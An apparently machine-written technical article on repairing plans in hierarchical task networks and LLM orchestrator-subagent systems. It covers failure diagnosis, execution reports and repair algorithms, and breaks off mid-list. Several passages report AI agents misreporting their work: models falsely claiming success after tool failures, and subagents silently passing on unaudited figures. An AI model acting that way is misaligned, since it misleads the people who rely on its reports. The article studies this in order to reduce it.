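# Repairing Plans from Execution Feedback in Hierarchical Agents

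## Plans, subtasks and the reports that come back

A hierarchical agent carries out a large task by splitting it into subtasks, handing those to other agents or simpler routines, and collecting an execution report after each attempt. A report may contain a result, an error message, a reading of the current state of the world, or an agent's own account of what it did. When reports show that the plan will not work as it stands, the system has to change something. One option is plan repair, which changes part of the plan but keeps its goal.

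The idea goes back about fifty years. *A Structure for Plans and Behavior* (Sacerdoti, 1975) described NOAH, a planner that used one hierarchical plan both to solve a problem and to monitor the execution of the solution. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) described a planner that could also replan when events departed from the plan. Agents built on language models have since adopted this arrangement, mostly with a model as the planner and prose reports instead of formal descriptions of the world.

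A recurring question in work on plan repair is what evidence there is that agents can use execution reports to fix plans that were wrong from the start, and not only plans that an outside event interrupted. Another is what separates a legitimate repair from a silent change of goal.

### Hierarchical task networks

Suppose a finance team asks an agent to compile 2025 sales for three regions, A, B and C, from audited accounts, by Friday. Each region keeps its accounts in its own currency, and the team wants a table in euros with a total at the bottom. An agent cannot execute "compile the sales" as a single step. It can open an archive, copy a figure or multiply by an exchange rate, so the request has to be broken into steps of that size.

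A hierarchical task network (HTN) connects tasks to the actions that carry them out. Its smallest units are actions, which an agent can execute directly. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and effects, which hold afterwards. Anything larger is a compound task, which a planner breaks into subtasks using a method. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) defines a method as a name with parameters, the compound task it applies to, a set of preconditions and a sequence of subtasks. If a task has several methods, the planner chooses one whose preconditions hold. It keeps breaking down tasks until only actions remain, and that sequence of actions is the plan.

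The record of these choices is the decomposition tree. As Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, define it, the original task sits at the root, each compound task has below it the method that the planner chose, each method has below it its subtasks, and the actions are the leaves. For the sales request the tree looks like this:

- Compile 2025 sales for three regions from audited accounts by Friday (method: collect, convert, add)
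  - Get region A's sales (method: use the region's main archive)
    - Open the archive, find the audited 2025 accounts, copy the sales figure
  - Get region B's sales (same method, same three actions)
  - Get region C's sales (same method, same three actions)
  - Convert the three figures into euros
  - Add them up
  - Write the table and send it to the finance team

"Get a region's sales" also has a method the planner did not pick, which fetches the same audited accounts from a second archive.

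HTN planning differs from most other planning in how it states the objective. A classical planner receives a description of the state it should bring about, while an HTN planner receives a task. According to *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019), a solution is any sequence of actions that is executable from the initial state and can be derived from the task by repeatedly applying the methods, which work much like the rules of a grammar. A plan therefore counts as correct if the methods permit it, even if the methods themselves are poor.

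That gap has caused trouble in practice. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) reports that the International Planning Competition of 2000 disqualified an HTN planner called SHOP. The stated reason was that SHOP's domain knowledge, meaning its methods and actions, was badly written, so its plans did not solve the competition's problems.

### Orchestrators and subagents

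In a system built on language models, the orchestrator holds the overall plan and assigns subtasks to other agents, called subagents. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A main agent splits the task and delegates the pieces. Each subagent works in its own context with a restricted set of tools and returns a concise summary. This can save time, because subagents can run in parallel, and the main agent does not have to read everything they read. Delegation is not always worthwhile. Ding and colleagues judged that 77 of the 166 office tasks in their benchmark needed no subagents.

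Little passes between the levels. According to the developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes Claude, the only content a developer passes from a parent agent to a subagent is a single written prompt. The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the parent's conversation. Only the subagent's final message returns, so the parent doesn't receive the searches, tool calls and failed attempts that led to it. A subagent can start its own subagents, so one request can grow into a tree of agents.

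*AOrchestra*, a 2026 framework, goes further in separating the top level from the work. Its orchestrator has two tools, one for delegating and one for finishing, and never acts on the environment itself. Once work has begun, it learns about the environment only from the reports it gets back, which contain a short summary of the result, any relevant files or references, and error messages or logs if the attempt failed.

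The resemblance to a decomposition tree is close enough that *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds an orchestration system directly on an HTN. A planner at the top splits the task, each leaf goes to a local orchestrator with its own workers, and results pass back up the tree. A parent task assembles its result only after all its children have returned theirs. In the sales example, three regional subagents would each send up a figure, and the total would be computed once all three had arrived.

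Two differences matter for repair, though. First, people write a classical planner's methods in advance, with preconditions that a program can check. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, a language model writes each decomposition during the run, and the system checks only that the subtasks cover the parent task and that their dependencies do not form a cycle. Second, a classical planner receives a state, which is a list of facts it can compare item by item with what it predicted. An orchestrator usually receives a paragraph written by an agent that saw only part of the situation. Deng and colleagues label each result "resolved" or "open", but a subtask counts as completed either way, so the tasks that depend on it may start before its goal has been achieved, using whatever evidence it produced.

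### Why a plan fails

On Wednesday the subagent for region C reports that the archive is unavailable. Three different situations could produce this report, and each needs its own remedy.

The world may have changed since the orchestrator made the plan. The archive's server, for example, was running then but has since gone down. Research on classical plan repair mostly addresses this case. Zaidins and colleagues describe plans that fail because outside events or other agents' actions have broken a precondition. In their formal treatment, the planner can compute the state that should result when an agent starts in state s₀ and executes the actions π, written γ(s₀, π), and compare it with the state the agent observes. If the two match, execution is normal and the plan needs no repair. If they differ, the plan may still work, because the remaining steps may not depend on what changed. If they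 do, the remedy is to find another way of doing the affected subtask.

A step can also fail because the executor made a mistake. For example, a subagent might mistype the address of a working archive. The plan then needs no change, but the step has to be repeated correctly. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which labels recorded robot failures, gives a physical example in which the gripper approaches the right mug but closes beside the handle and rises without the mug.

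Language-model agents also drift, less visibly, from the plans they have just written. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans, then passed each plan to a general-purpose executor that picks one action at a time. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, only about 22% to 27% of runs, depending on the model, carried out the declared steps in order. This measure is strict, because a single skipped step fails the run, and an agent may be right to abandon a poor plan. Still, success on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92% when the researchers used executors that enforce the declared kind of plan. Some of that gain probably comes from trying several candidate plans and keeping the most promising run, as the best-performing executor on ALFWorld does.

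The remaining possibility is that the plan was badly formed and could not have achieved the goal even if every step had gone as written and nothing in the world had changed. For example, it may have sent the subagent to an archive that closed in 2024. Retrying the plan will never help, so the agent has to change the decomposition.

A badly formed plan can run without producing an error. Suppose the last steps of the sales plan are in the wrong order, so the orchestrator adds up the regional figures before converting them to one currency. Sales are 40 million euros in region A, 30 million pounds in region B and 900 million yen in region C. The orchestrator gets a meaningless total of 970 million, which the conversion step then multiplies by an exchange rate. Every archive opens and every subagent reports success. By Zaidins and colleagues' test, execution is normal, because each action had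 exactly the effect the planner predicted. This is not a fair objection to their account, which starts from a plan that solves the problem.

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, use the term "latent failure" for a mistake that violates no precondition and gives no sign at the time. Their example is a kitchen robot that slices raw chicken and then uses the unwashed board for salad vegetables. They had six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write complete plans for 100 cooking tasks, then ran the plans in a simulated kitchen. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of the plans contained a latent failure. The models wrote these plans in one go, without feedback, and newer models may do better.

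Most of the plans also contained noisy errors, such as chopping before fetching the knife. An orchestrator that reads "no knife" in a report could easily conclude that somebody had moved it, when the plan had left out a step. Oota and colleagues point out that success or failure alone cannot distinguish a poor plan from poor execution of a good one. The annotators of *WorldFailBench* label a failure "indeterminate" when they cannot identify its type reliably, for instance because something blocks the camera's view at the decisive moment.

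### Repair, replanning and goal revision

Suppose the archive really is down. The orchestrator can repair the plan by switching region C to the second archive, which holds the same audited accounts. One branch of the tree changes, the figures for A and B are kept, and the finance team gets what it asked for. How a planner finds the right branch, and how far up the tree it has to go, depends on the repair algorithm. The orchestrator could instead replan, which means making a new plan for the same goal from the current state. For example, it could discard the rest of the plan and ask the auditors for a single file covering all three regions.

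A plan's stability is how much of it survives when it is revised. The term comes from *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006), which compared repair with replanning. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured stability on travel itineraries that had lost a flight, a hotel or an attraction. An HTN repair program succeeded in 96.8% of 500 cases, and the best full replanner tested succeeded in 97.0%. Successful repairs changed one item on average and kept about 93% of the itinerary, while the replanner changed between six and seven and kept about 65%. The replanner had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, which accounts for part of the gap.

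Both strategies held the traveller's request fixed. Yuan and colleagues state that the original requirements "are not silently relaxed". In 125 of the 500 cases no valid itinerary existed, so the correct response was to report that. They distinguish these cases from a failure to find an itinerary, which does not prove that none exists.

Goal revision is a change in what counts as success, including dropping or loosening a requirement. If the orchestrator fills in region C from unaudited figures, it has revised the goal, because the team asked for audited accounts. Delivering on Monday or leaving region C out would also revise the goal. If the orchestrator tells the team about the change, the team can accept or refuse it. Putting the unaudited figure in the table without telling the team is a silent revision, even if the figure later turns out to be right.

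Goal revision is legitimate in itself. Rizzo and colleagues work on agents whose job includes changing goals, such as a rescue boat that interrupts its survey of a coastline to pick up a survivor. Their model treats repairing a plan, expanding the goal into a new plan, deferring the goal, reformulating it and dropping it as distinct responses. The agent stores what went wrong (a violated precondition, a missing effect, a missed deadline) so that it can choose among them. The boat's designers wrote the conditions for new goals in advance, whereas the finance team gave nobody permission to skip the audit.

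Published usage is looser than these definitions. Fox and colleagues include changes in the goals as well as changes in the world among the reasons for repairing a plan, so "repair" in the older literature can cover both. The narrower sense is more useful for hierarchical agents because a requirement can get lost between levels by accident. The orchestrator may leave the word "audited" out of its prompt, so the subagent for region C has no reason to avoid a draft ledger. Or the subagent may find that the figure is unaudited but omit this from its summary, and the orchestrator then copies the number into the table as if it were audited.

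## Noticing a failure, finding its cause and reporting it

An agent can repair a plan only after it notices that something is wrong. In *Execution Monitoring*, Fritz (2005) splits monitoring into detecting a difference between what the plan predicted and what the agent observes, diagnosing its cause, and deciding whether it matters. Often the difference doesn't matter. For example, if region A's archive takes ten minutes to open instead of one, the finance team still gets its table by Friday.

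### Watching a plan as it runs

As Georgievski and Aiello describe it, SIADEX, an HTN planner from 2005, tests an action's preconditions before the action starts and afterwards tests whether the expected effects have appeared. It also checks that actions start and finish on time. It monitors the plan's causal structure, the record of what each step supplies to later steps, so it can detect a broken link before the later step comes up. Human experts can also report problems during the run, which helps because a program can check only the conditions that somebody has written down.

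O-Plan2, from the University of Edinburgh, records a plan's causal structure in two tables. An effects table lists what each action should bring about, and a conditions table lists what later actions need and which earlier action supplies it. Drabble, Dalton and Tate illustrate the tables in *Repairing Plans On-the-fly* with a plan to evacuate people from the fictional island of Pacifica. In that plan, checking out a truck should establish that its engine works, and the drive to collect evacuees needs a working engine.

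When an action ends, the planner receives either a success message or a list of the effects that failed to appear. It deletes those effects from the effects table, then checks the conditions table for later actions that need them. If there are none, it ignores the failure. If the conditions table lists another action that supplies the same effect, the planner relies on that action. It starts a repair only when no valid action is left to supply a needed condition.

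The planner can sometimes predict a failure before any action goes wrong. When a landslide closes the road from Abyss to Barnacle, the planner compares the landslide's effects with the conditions table, finds a drive that needs the road open, and can predict that the drive will fail. A dead engine discovered when a truck is checked out, by contrast, is a failure that has already happened. The planner records the landslide even if no current step needs the road, since the closure may matter later. Early warning is valuable because some remedies take time. In the Pacifica demonstration, a crew could tow a broken truck to the airport for repair if the schedule allowed; otherwise, a helicopter or another truck had to collect the passengers.

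Simpler monitors raise more false alarms. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* contrasts monitoring every precondition of every future action with the more common practice of replanning whenever the agent reaches an unexpected state. Fritz and McIlraith argue in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* that this common practice often causes unnecessary replanning. O-Plan2 avoids some of this replanning by ignoring effects that nothing depends on.

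Badly formed plans are harder to catch, because the monitor takes its expectations from the plan itself. Fritz describes an early example in the program that ran plans on the robot Shakey in the 1970s. Before each action, the program looked for the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps would still reach the goal, and continued from there. The robot could therefore skip steps that had become unnecessary by luck and repeat steps that had failed. But if the planner's description of an action included an effect that the action never had, the robot could repeat that action forever.

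The sales plan that adds up three currencies before converting them has the opposite problem, because no expectation fails. A monitor could catch the mistake only if whoever wrote the addition step had listed "all figures are in the same currency" among its preconditions.

### Error messages, tests and model judges

Classical monitors also start from input that has already been interpreted. Wilkins notes that SIPE received new information as predicates, which are formal statements such as "the road is closed", so it avoided the difficult problem of deriving them from sensor readings. Language-model agents face a similar problem whenever they read a web page, log or written report.

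Error messages are the easiest evidence to use. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that plants faults between agents and their tools, and rates tool errors and timeouts as easy to detect because they are marked in the log. Other faults, such as a corrupted reply or a request sent to the wrong agent, may not produce an error. An error can also be a false alarm, such as when an archive times out once but opens on the next attempt.

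Tests can catch mistakes that produce no error message, though sometimes late. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that is discovered only when a test suite fails many steps later. A test can also give the wrong result if its requirement is too loose or too strict. If it checks only that the sales table has three regions and a total in euros, the table with the meaningless total will pass. If it requires the total to match to the cent, a correct table may fail because of rounding. A test program that crashes doesn't show whether the table is correct.

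When no test exists, developers often ask another model to judge whether the agent has met a subgoal. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals and compared such judges with people on them. For each step of a recorded run, the judge had to decide which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The researchers scored the answers with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that weights rare and common answers equally.

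GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, nearly matched people at recognising a completed subgoal (94.3 against 97.6), but scored much lower at recognising whether a subgoal was feasible (61.9 against 91.6). People marked 15.3% of cases infeasible and Sol marked 5.1%, so it missed at least about two-thirds of the cases people marked. With its reasoning switched off, it marked 9.7%. Missing infeasible subgoals is a serious weakness for plan repair, because an infeasible subgoal, such as choosing a menu option that does not exist, is often a flaw in the plan. People also find feasibility harder to judge than completion. A feasible subgoal can look impossible when the option it needs is hidden in an unopened submenu.

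Predicting failure is harder for these agents than for O-Plan2. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested methods that estimate a run's risk of failure from its first part. They scored each method by how often it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On tau-bench, where an agent uses tools while talking to a simulated user, no method reached 0.70, even when it could read the whole run.

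Scores were higher on the software tasks of SWE-Gym, where a statistical model that used only the size of the first quarter of a run reached 0.794. However, failed runs there tend to be short, and an agent can't tell where the first quarter ends until the run is over, so it could not use this score as a warning while it works. A risk score also gives a planner much less information than O-Plan2's conditions table, which identifies the step that will fail and the condition it lacks.

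### Finding the cause

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that blames a failed run on the last visible error confuses detecting the failure with finding its cause. If the finance team rejects the sales table, for example, the mistake was in the order of the earlier steps, not in the last step of writing the table.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, made finding the cause of a failure a measurable task. An agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if the failed run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step and later steps that followed correctly from it. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause.

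The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated all but one of the systems. The exception was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, sometimes visiting the websites an agent had used to see what it could have found there. This took about 84 hours in all. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled these by discussion.

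The researchers then tested three ways of having GPT-4o search the logs. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% correct. Going step by step worked best for naming the step, with 14.2% correct, while random guessing would have scored 11.6%, averaged in the same way. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

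On the shorter logs, GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy rose from 15.3% to 25.5% when it could see the right answer to the original task, which an agent repairing a live plan usually can't. The methods did better in aggregate, with all three correctly identifying the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't show an orchestrator what went wrong in the current run.

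Newer models are much better at identifying the decisive step. On the 126 shorter Who&When runs, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named it 45% to 50% of the time after reading the whole log at once. GPT-4o had named it about 13% of the time with the same approach.

Better methods also help. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used the results of earlier steps, mark suspicious steps and trace how each error spread. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, and another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, which led to a wrong count at step 19. DeFA identified step 16 as the decisive one, as the human annotators had. With the model GLM-5.2, it found the decisive step in 52.7% of all 184 Who&When failures, compared with 17.9% when the same model read the log in one go.

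Two other 2026 projects show how much the results depend on the runs. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small statistical model on labelled failures to rank the steps of a run by their wording. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected long runs and built RCTA, a method that compares suspicious steps with the instructions that led to them.

| Failed runs | Average length | Method | Exact step found |
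|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When: 184 natural failures | 22 steps | DeFA | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro: 6,257 planted errors | 6 steps | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant: 218 natural failures | 27 steps | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| LongRCA Bench: 1,140 natural failures | 156 steps | RCTA | 24.1% |

RecordRoute's drop from 90.9% on planted errors to 27.1% on natural ones is partly because the planted errors sat in much shorter runs and the model had thousands of them to learn from. Still, an orchestrator has to deal with natural failures, so the lower figures are the better guide. RCTA reached 30.0% on a 200-run sample of LongRCA Bench when it used GPT-5.6 Sol in place of the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

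Finding the exact step is difficult partly because it is often debatable. When two people independently labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. They agreed on which role was responsible in 66.1% of cases. RCTA named the right role in 51.1% of runs, though always naming the role most often responsible for each type of task would have scored about 40%.

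When repairing a plan, it is often most useful to ask whether the instruction or its execution was at fault. Under LongRCA Bench's rule, the cause is the instruction if it already contained the decisive error and the recipient carried it out faithfully, or the recipient's step if the recipient departed from a sound instruction. In the sales example, the orchestrator would be at fault for sending a subagent to an archive that closed in 2024, and the subagent would be at fault for mistyping the address of a working archive.

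An agent also needs to know what kind of error occurred, and models are poor at this too. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 classified about 18% to 21% of failures correctly when given only the log and a list of error types. A more structured analysis raised this to 42% to 46%.

Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. Deng, Zheng and colleagues fed DeFA's findings into a system that turns past runs into written advice for later ones. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the same system ran without DeFA. This is evidence that diagnosis helps agents learn, but it does not show that they can use it to fix the plan that failed.

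### What a usable report contains

A planner several levels up may see none of this evidence except what a subagent chooses to pass on. "Region C failed" is not much use to it. A report it could act on would look more like this:

- **Tried:** opened region C's main archive at 10:05 and again at 10:20.
- **Observed:** the connection timed out both times.
- **Still open:** the audited 2025 sales figure for region C.
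- **Evidence:** the two error messages and the address used.

From this report, the orchestrator can tell that a third immediate attempt is unlikely to help and that only one branch of the plan needs attention. It can also compare the address with the one it intended, which might reveal a typo. The subagent kept its observations separate from its conclusions. It did not report that the server was down, which would have been a guess, because a wrong address can also cause a timeout.

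Models do not reliably write such reports. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failure-Transparent Agents* with 100 invented tasks in which a tool had already failed. There were 20 tasks for each of five kinds of failure: a page the agent could not retrieve, a missing attachment, a program that failed to run, a refused permission and out-of-date data. The model saw the user's request and the tool's failure, and had to write a reply. The researchers had decided in advance what evidence a true claim of success would need, so they could check each reply against it.

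A fifth of the tasks had neutral prompts. The others pressured the model by signalling an expected answer, stressing urgency, forcing a choice or asking it to conceal the failure. Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, which produced 3,600 replies for people to score. The first set, the baseline, asked only for an accurate and helpful answer. The second told the model not to claim anything it had not observed and to disclose the limitation. The third, an "evidence contract", required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

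| Share of replies | Baseline | Told to be transparent | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful to the user | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

More capable models were not more honest by default. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34.0% of baseline replies, the highest rate of the six models, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 6.0%. Under the evidence contract, Sonnet 5's rate fell to zero.

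The baseline figures do not measure how often agents misreport in ordinary use, because most of the prompts applied pressure. Among the first three models tested, forced-choice tasks produced false success 85.0% of the time, accounting for 17 percentage points of those models' average false-success rate of 28.5%. Neutral, urgent and expected-answer prompts produced almost no false success. The experiment cannot establish that forcing a choice makes models misreport, because Zhu and colleagues wrote different tasks for each of the five conditions. The forced-choice tasks may have been harder to answer honestly for other reasons.

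The contract changed the wording, the rules and the layout together, so it is unclear which part helped. The benchmark has no tasks in which the tool worked, so it cannot show whether the contract makes agents report failure when they have succeeded. The tasks were also mostly single steps with no other agents involved.

Even so, an orchestrator can easily create a forced choice by accident. If it asks a subagent for "region C's figure, number only", the subagent has no way to explain that the archive was unavailable. Adding the four fields to the prompt takes little effort.

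### Checking a report that may be wrong

A planner that doubts a report can check the environment directly. The orchestrator could open the file the subagent cites, find the figure and confirm that an auditor signed the accounts. It could also rerun a test instead of accepting that the test passed. An orchestrator like the one in *AOrchestra*, which never acts on the environment itself, would have to send another subagent. That subagent should get the question without the first one's answer, so it has to look for itself.

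Checking everything would cancel much of the benefit of delegating. According to Georgievski and Aiello, O-Plan2 can monitor every action, only particular actions, or just the completion of the whole plan. It is sensible to prioritize claims that many later steps depend on. In the sales plan, these include the currency of each regional figure, because one mistake makes the total wrong.

A planner can make some checks without observing the environment again. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) mentions earlier work in which tools issue signed receipts, so that a planner can detect when an agent has invented a tool call. A receipt can prove that the subagent opened the archive, but not that it copied the audited figure rather than the draft beside it.

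Claims are best checked early, before they pass through several agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that an error gains authority each time an agent relays it. A figure that one subagent calls "probably audited" may have become "audited" by the time it reaches the table. The paper's remedies include separate validation agents that inspect results at each handover, and saved checkpoints that let the system undo actions based on a false report. Validators can be wrong too, as the OSWorld-Pro judges were about feasibility, so a validator that consults the archive is more useful than one that only rereads the subagent's account.

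If no check can settle the matter, the orchestrator should keep the subtask open and delay the steps that depend on it. It can still convert the figures for regions A and B while it waits for region C.

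## Repairing a hierarchical task network step by step

Once a planner has identified which condition failed, it must select how much of the plan to rebuild. The decomposition tree records which task each action serves, so if an action fails, the planner can look for another method for that task.

Zaidins and colleagues compared three recent algorithms for repairing HTN plans: SHOPFIXER, IPYHOPPER and REWRITE. The algorithms define repair differently, so one may be able to repair a plan that another cannot.

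### When a plan needs repair

When an agent has executed some of a plan's actions, the executed part of the tree contains everything up to the last of those actions, and the unexecuted part contains the rest. A task can span both parts. For example, if a subagent has opened region C's archive but has not yet copied the figure, the task "get region C's sales" is partially executed.

If the agent observes a state s′ that differs from the predicted one, the planner has to check whether the rest of the plan can still run from s′.

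In a lenient check, the planner simulates the remaining actions from s′ and tests only whether each action's preconditions hold just before it executes. A strict check also tests the preconditions of the methods that put those actions in the plan. A method's preconditions must hold when its first subtask begins, so the first action under the method inherits them. If the method's task is itself the first subtask of a higher method, the action inherits that method's preconditions too, and so on up the tree.

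Zaidins and colleagues write pre(x) for the preconditions of x alone and pre\*(x) for the full set, with ∪ meaning "together with":

- For a method m that breaks down a task t, pre\*(m) = pre(m) ∪ pre\*(t).
- For a compound task t, pre\*(t) = pre\*(m) if t is the first subtask of a method m. Otherwise it is empty.
- For an action a, pre\*(a) = pre(a) ∪ pre\*(m) if a is the first subtask of a method m. Otherwise it is just pre(a).

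The two checks can give different results. Suppose the actions for region C require only that the archive is online, while the method "use the region's main archive" requires that an auditor has signed the accounts. Before the subagent starts on region C, the auditor withdraws the signature. Every action can still run, so the plan passes the lenient check, but it fails the strict one because "open the archive" inherits the method's condition.

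Planners have long kept records of such dependencies. *A Theory of Plan Modification* (Kambhampati, 1990) describes PRIAR, a system that stores a "validation structure" with each plan. Each entry lists an effect, the step that produces it, the condition it satisfies and the step that needs that condition. When PRIAR reuses a plan in a new situation, it looks for entries that have failed, gone missing or become unnecessary. It then removes the parts of the plan that no longer have a purpose and adds tasks to supply whatever is missing. In block-stacking tests, this saved 20% to 98% of the effort of planning from scratch. Kambhampati and Hendler published a fuller version of the theory in 1992.

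PRIAR handled changes to the problem but not failures during execution. Ayan, Kuter and colleagues (2007) tested HOTRiDE, which uses a similar record to repair a plan while it is running, on simulated evacuations. HOTRiDE climbs the task hierarchy from the failed action until it reaches a failed task whose parent is still sound, then decomposes that task again. If the new actions no longer supply something a later task needs, it repairs the later task too.

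### SHOPFIXER: following causal links

Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, built SHOPFIXER on SHOP3, a successor to the planner SHOP. Whenever SHOP3 adds a task t to a plan, it stores a causal link ⟨e, p, t⟩ for each of the task's preconditions, recording that action e made the fact p true and that t needs p. O-Plan2's tables hold much the same information about actions, but in SHOPFIXER t can also be a compound task, whose method has preconditions of its own. SHOPFIXER uses these links to carry out the strict check.

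A repair goes as follows:

1. An unexpected event makes p false. SHOPFIXER looks up p and finds the first task in the remaining plan that needs it. If there is none, the plan continues unchanged.
2. SHOPFIXER moves to the compound task directly above the broken one, since that is where the planner decided to include the broken task.
3. It freezes the actions that the agent has already executed, adds the event's effects to the state, and restarts the planner from that decision.
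4. If no method works there, it returns to an earlier decision. It can revise decisions that the planner made before the event, but it cannot undo actions.

If a task and its parent are both broken, SHOPFIXER starts with the parent, because repairing only the child would leave it inside a method whose conditions no longer hold.

When the search reaches a dead end, SHOPFIXER uses backjumping, which skips decisions that don't affect the failure. Chronological backtracking, the simpler alternative, undoes decisions one at a time, starting with the most recent. Suppose a planner has chosen archives for regions A, B and C in that order, and finds that no archive works for C. Backjumping can take it straight back to the decision to collect the three figures separately, whereas chronological backtracking would first try region B's second archive and then region A's, although neither affects region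 C.

Goldman and colleagues found that storing the links adds a modest amount of work during planning. The links can also raise false alarms. If a task needs either of two facts, SHOP3 may link it to only one of them, so losing that fact looks like a failure even when the other still holds. Goldman and colleagues accept this because working out exactly which tasks are broken could be very slow. As a result, SHOPFIXER sometimes replans unnecessarily, but it does not miss a real break.

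SHOPFIXER also discards some work it could have kept. When it repairs one subtask of a method, it drops the details of the subtasks that follow. If region A's archive failed, it would have to replan regions B and C, although it might well arrive at the same steps.

### IPYHOPPER: simulating the rest of the plan

A planner can store causal links only if it can read each action's preconditions and effects. IPyHOP, introduced in *HTN Replanning from the Middle* (Bansod, Patra and colleagues, 2022), cannot do this because its actions and methods are ordinary Python code, with no separate list of preconditions and effects. When an action fails, IPyHOP discards the rest of the tree and plans it again.

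*Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair* (Zaidins, Roberts and Nau, 2023) extended this planner into IPYHOPPER, which discovers dependencies by running the remaining plan in a simulator. The paper illustrates this with a plan of twelve actions, o₁ to o₁₂, in which o₁₁ relies on an effect of o₇. When o₇ fails during execution, IPyHOP would remove nine nodes from the tree.

IPYHOPPER instead removes only the nodes below o₇'s parent task. It decomposes that task again, which yields two new actions, o₁₃ and o₁₄, and then simulates the plan from there. Actions o₈, o₉ and o₁₀ run as before, but o₁₁ fails because neither new action provides what it needed from o₇. IPYHOPPER therefore decomposes the task above o₁₁ again, which yields o₁₅, and the simulation then reaches the end of the plan. The repair keeps o₈, o₉ and o₁₀ and needs no explicit record that o₁₁ depended on o₇.

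If no method works at the point of failure, IPYHOPPER moves up one level and tries again there. If a later failure has no repair, it goes back to the previous repair and looks for a different one. If it runs out of options at the root of the tree, it reports that no repair exists. This is chronological backtracking, so it can be slow when the decision at fault was made much earlier.

IPYHOPPER checks a method's preconditions only when it plans or repairs the part of the tree containing that method, so it applies the lenient check to everything else. In the example of the withdrawn signature, it would leave region C's branch unchanged, and the subagent would copy an unaudited figure. A developer using IPYHOPPER should therefore attach a requirement like the audit to the actions themselves.

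Zaidins, Roberts and Nau ran each test configuration 100 times on simulated rescue missions, where an agent can get into a state it can't recover from. IPyHOP got stuck in at least one run on 82 of the 9,588 solvable configurations, and IPYHOPPER never did. They caution that IPYHOPPER doesn't suit every domain as it stands, and that the conditions that guarantee its repairs are correct are not yet well defined.

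The travel study by Yuan and colleagues also used IPYHOPPER for HTN repair. Some recent agent frameworks limit repairs in similar ways. *Atomic Task Graph* (2026) traces failed steps to their lowest common ancestor and freezes the rest of the plan. *LOGIV* (2026), which repairs robot plans, can replace more of the plan when a first attempt fails, though it does not guarantee the smallest repair.

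### REWRITE: keeping the actions already taken

A planner that starts afresh from the current state can break a rule the hierarchy was meant to enforce. *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation* (Höller, Bercher and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toll road example. A driver owes one toll for each stretch of road inside a city centre and pays on the way out. The methods ensure the driver pays the right number of tolls by adding one payment to the plan for every such stretch.

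The original plan uses three stretches, from C to G, G to F and F to H, followed by three payments. After the first stretch, the driver reaches G and finds the road to F closed. A planner that starts afresh from G produces a route through E with three more stretches and three payments. By the end of this route, the driver has used four stretches but paid for only three. The new plan is correct for a journey that begins at G, but it omits the payment for the stretch from C to G.

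A more local repair would have avoided this mistake. If the planner replaces only the task of getting from G to H, the payment for the first stretch stays in the plan, because it belongs to a task higher up the tree.

Höller and colleagues avoid the problem through their definition of a repaired plan. It must begin with exactly the actions the agent has already executed, and the methods must be able to produce the whole sequence from the original task. The remaining actions must also be executable despite the unexpected change.

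REWRITE, the name that Zaidins and colleagues give to this approach, needs no special repair program. It turns the situation into a new planning problem whose solutions are the repaired plans, and any suitable HTN planner can then solve it. If the agent has executed m actions, the new problem differs from the old one in five ways:

- It has a counter, made of the facts l₀ to lₘ. Only l₀ is true at the start.
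- It has a copy of each executed action. The copy of action number i can run only when lᵢ₋₁ is true, and it replaces lᵢ₋₁ with lᵢ. The copies can therefore run only in the original order.
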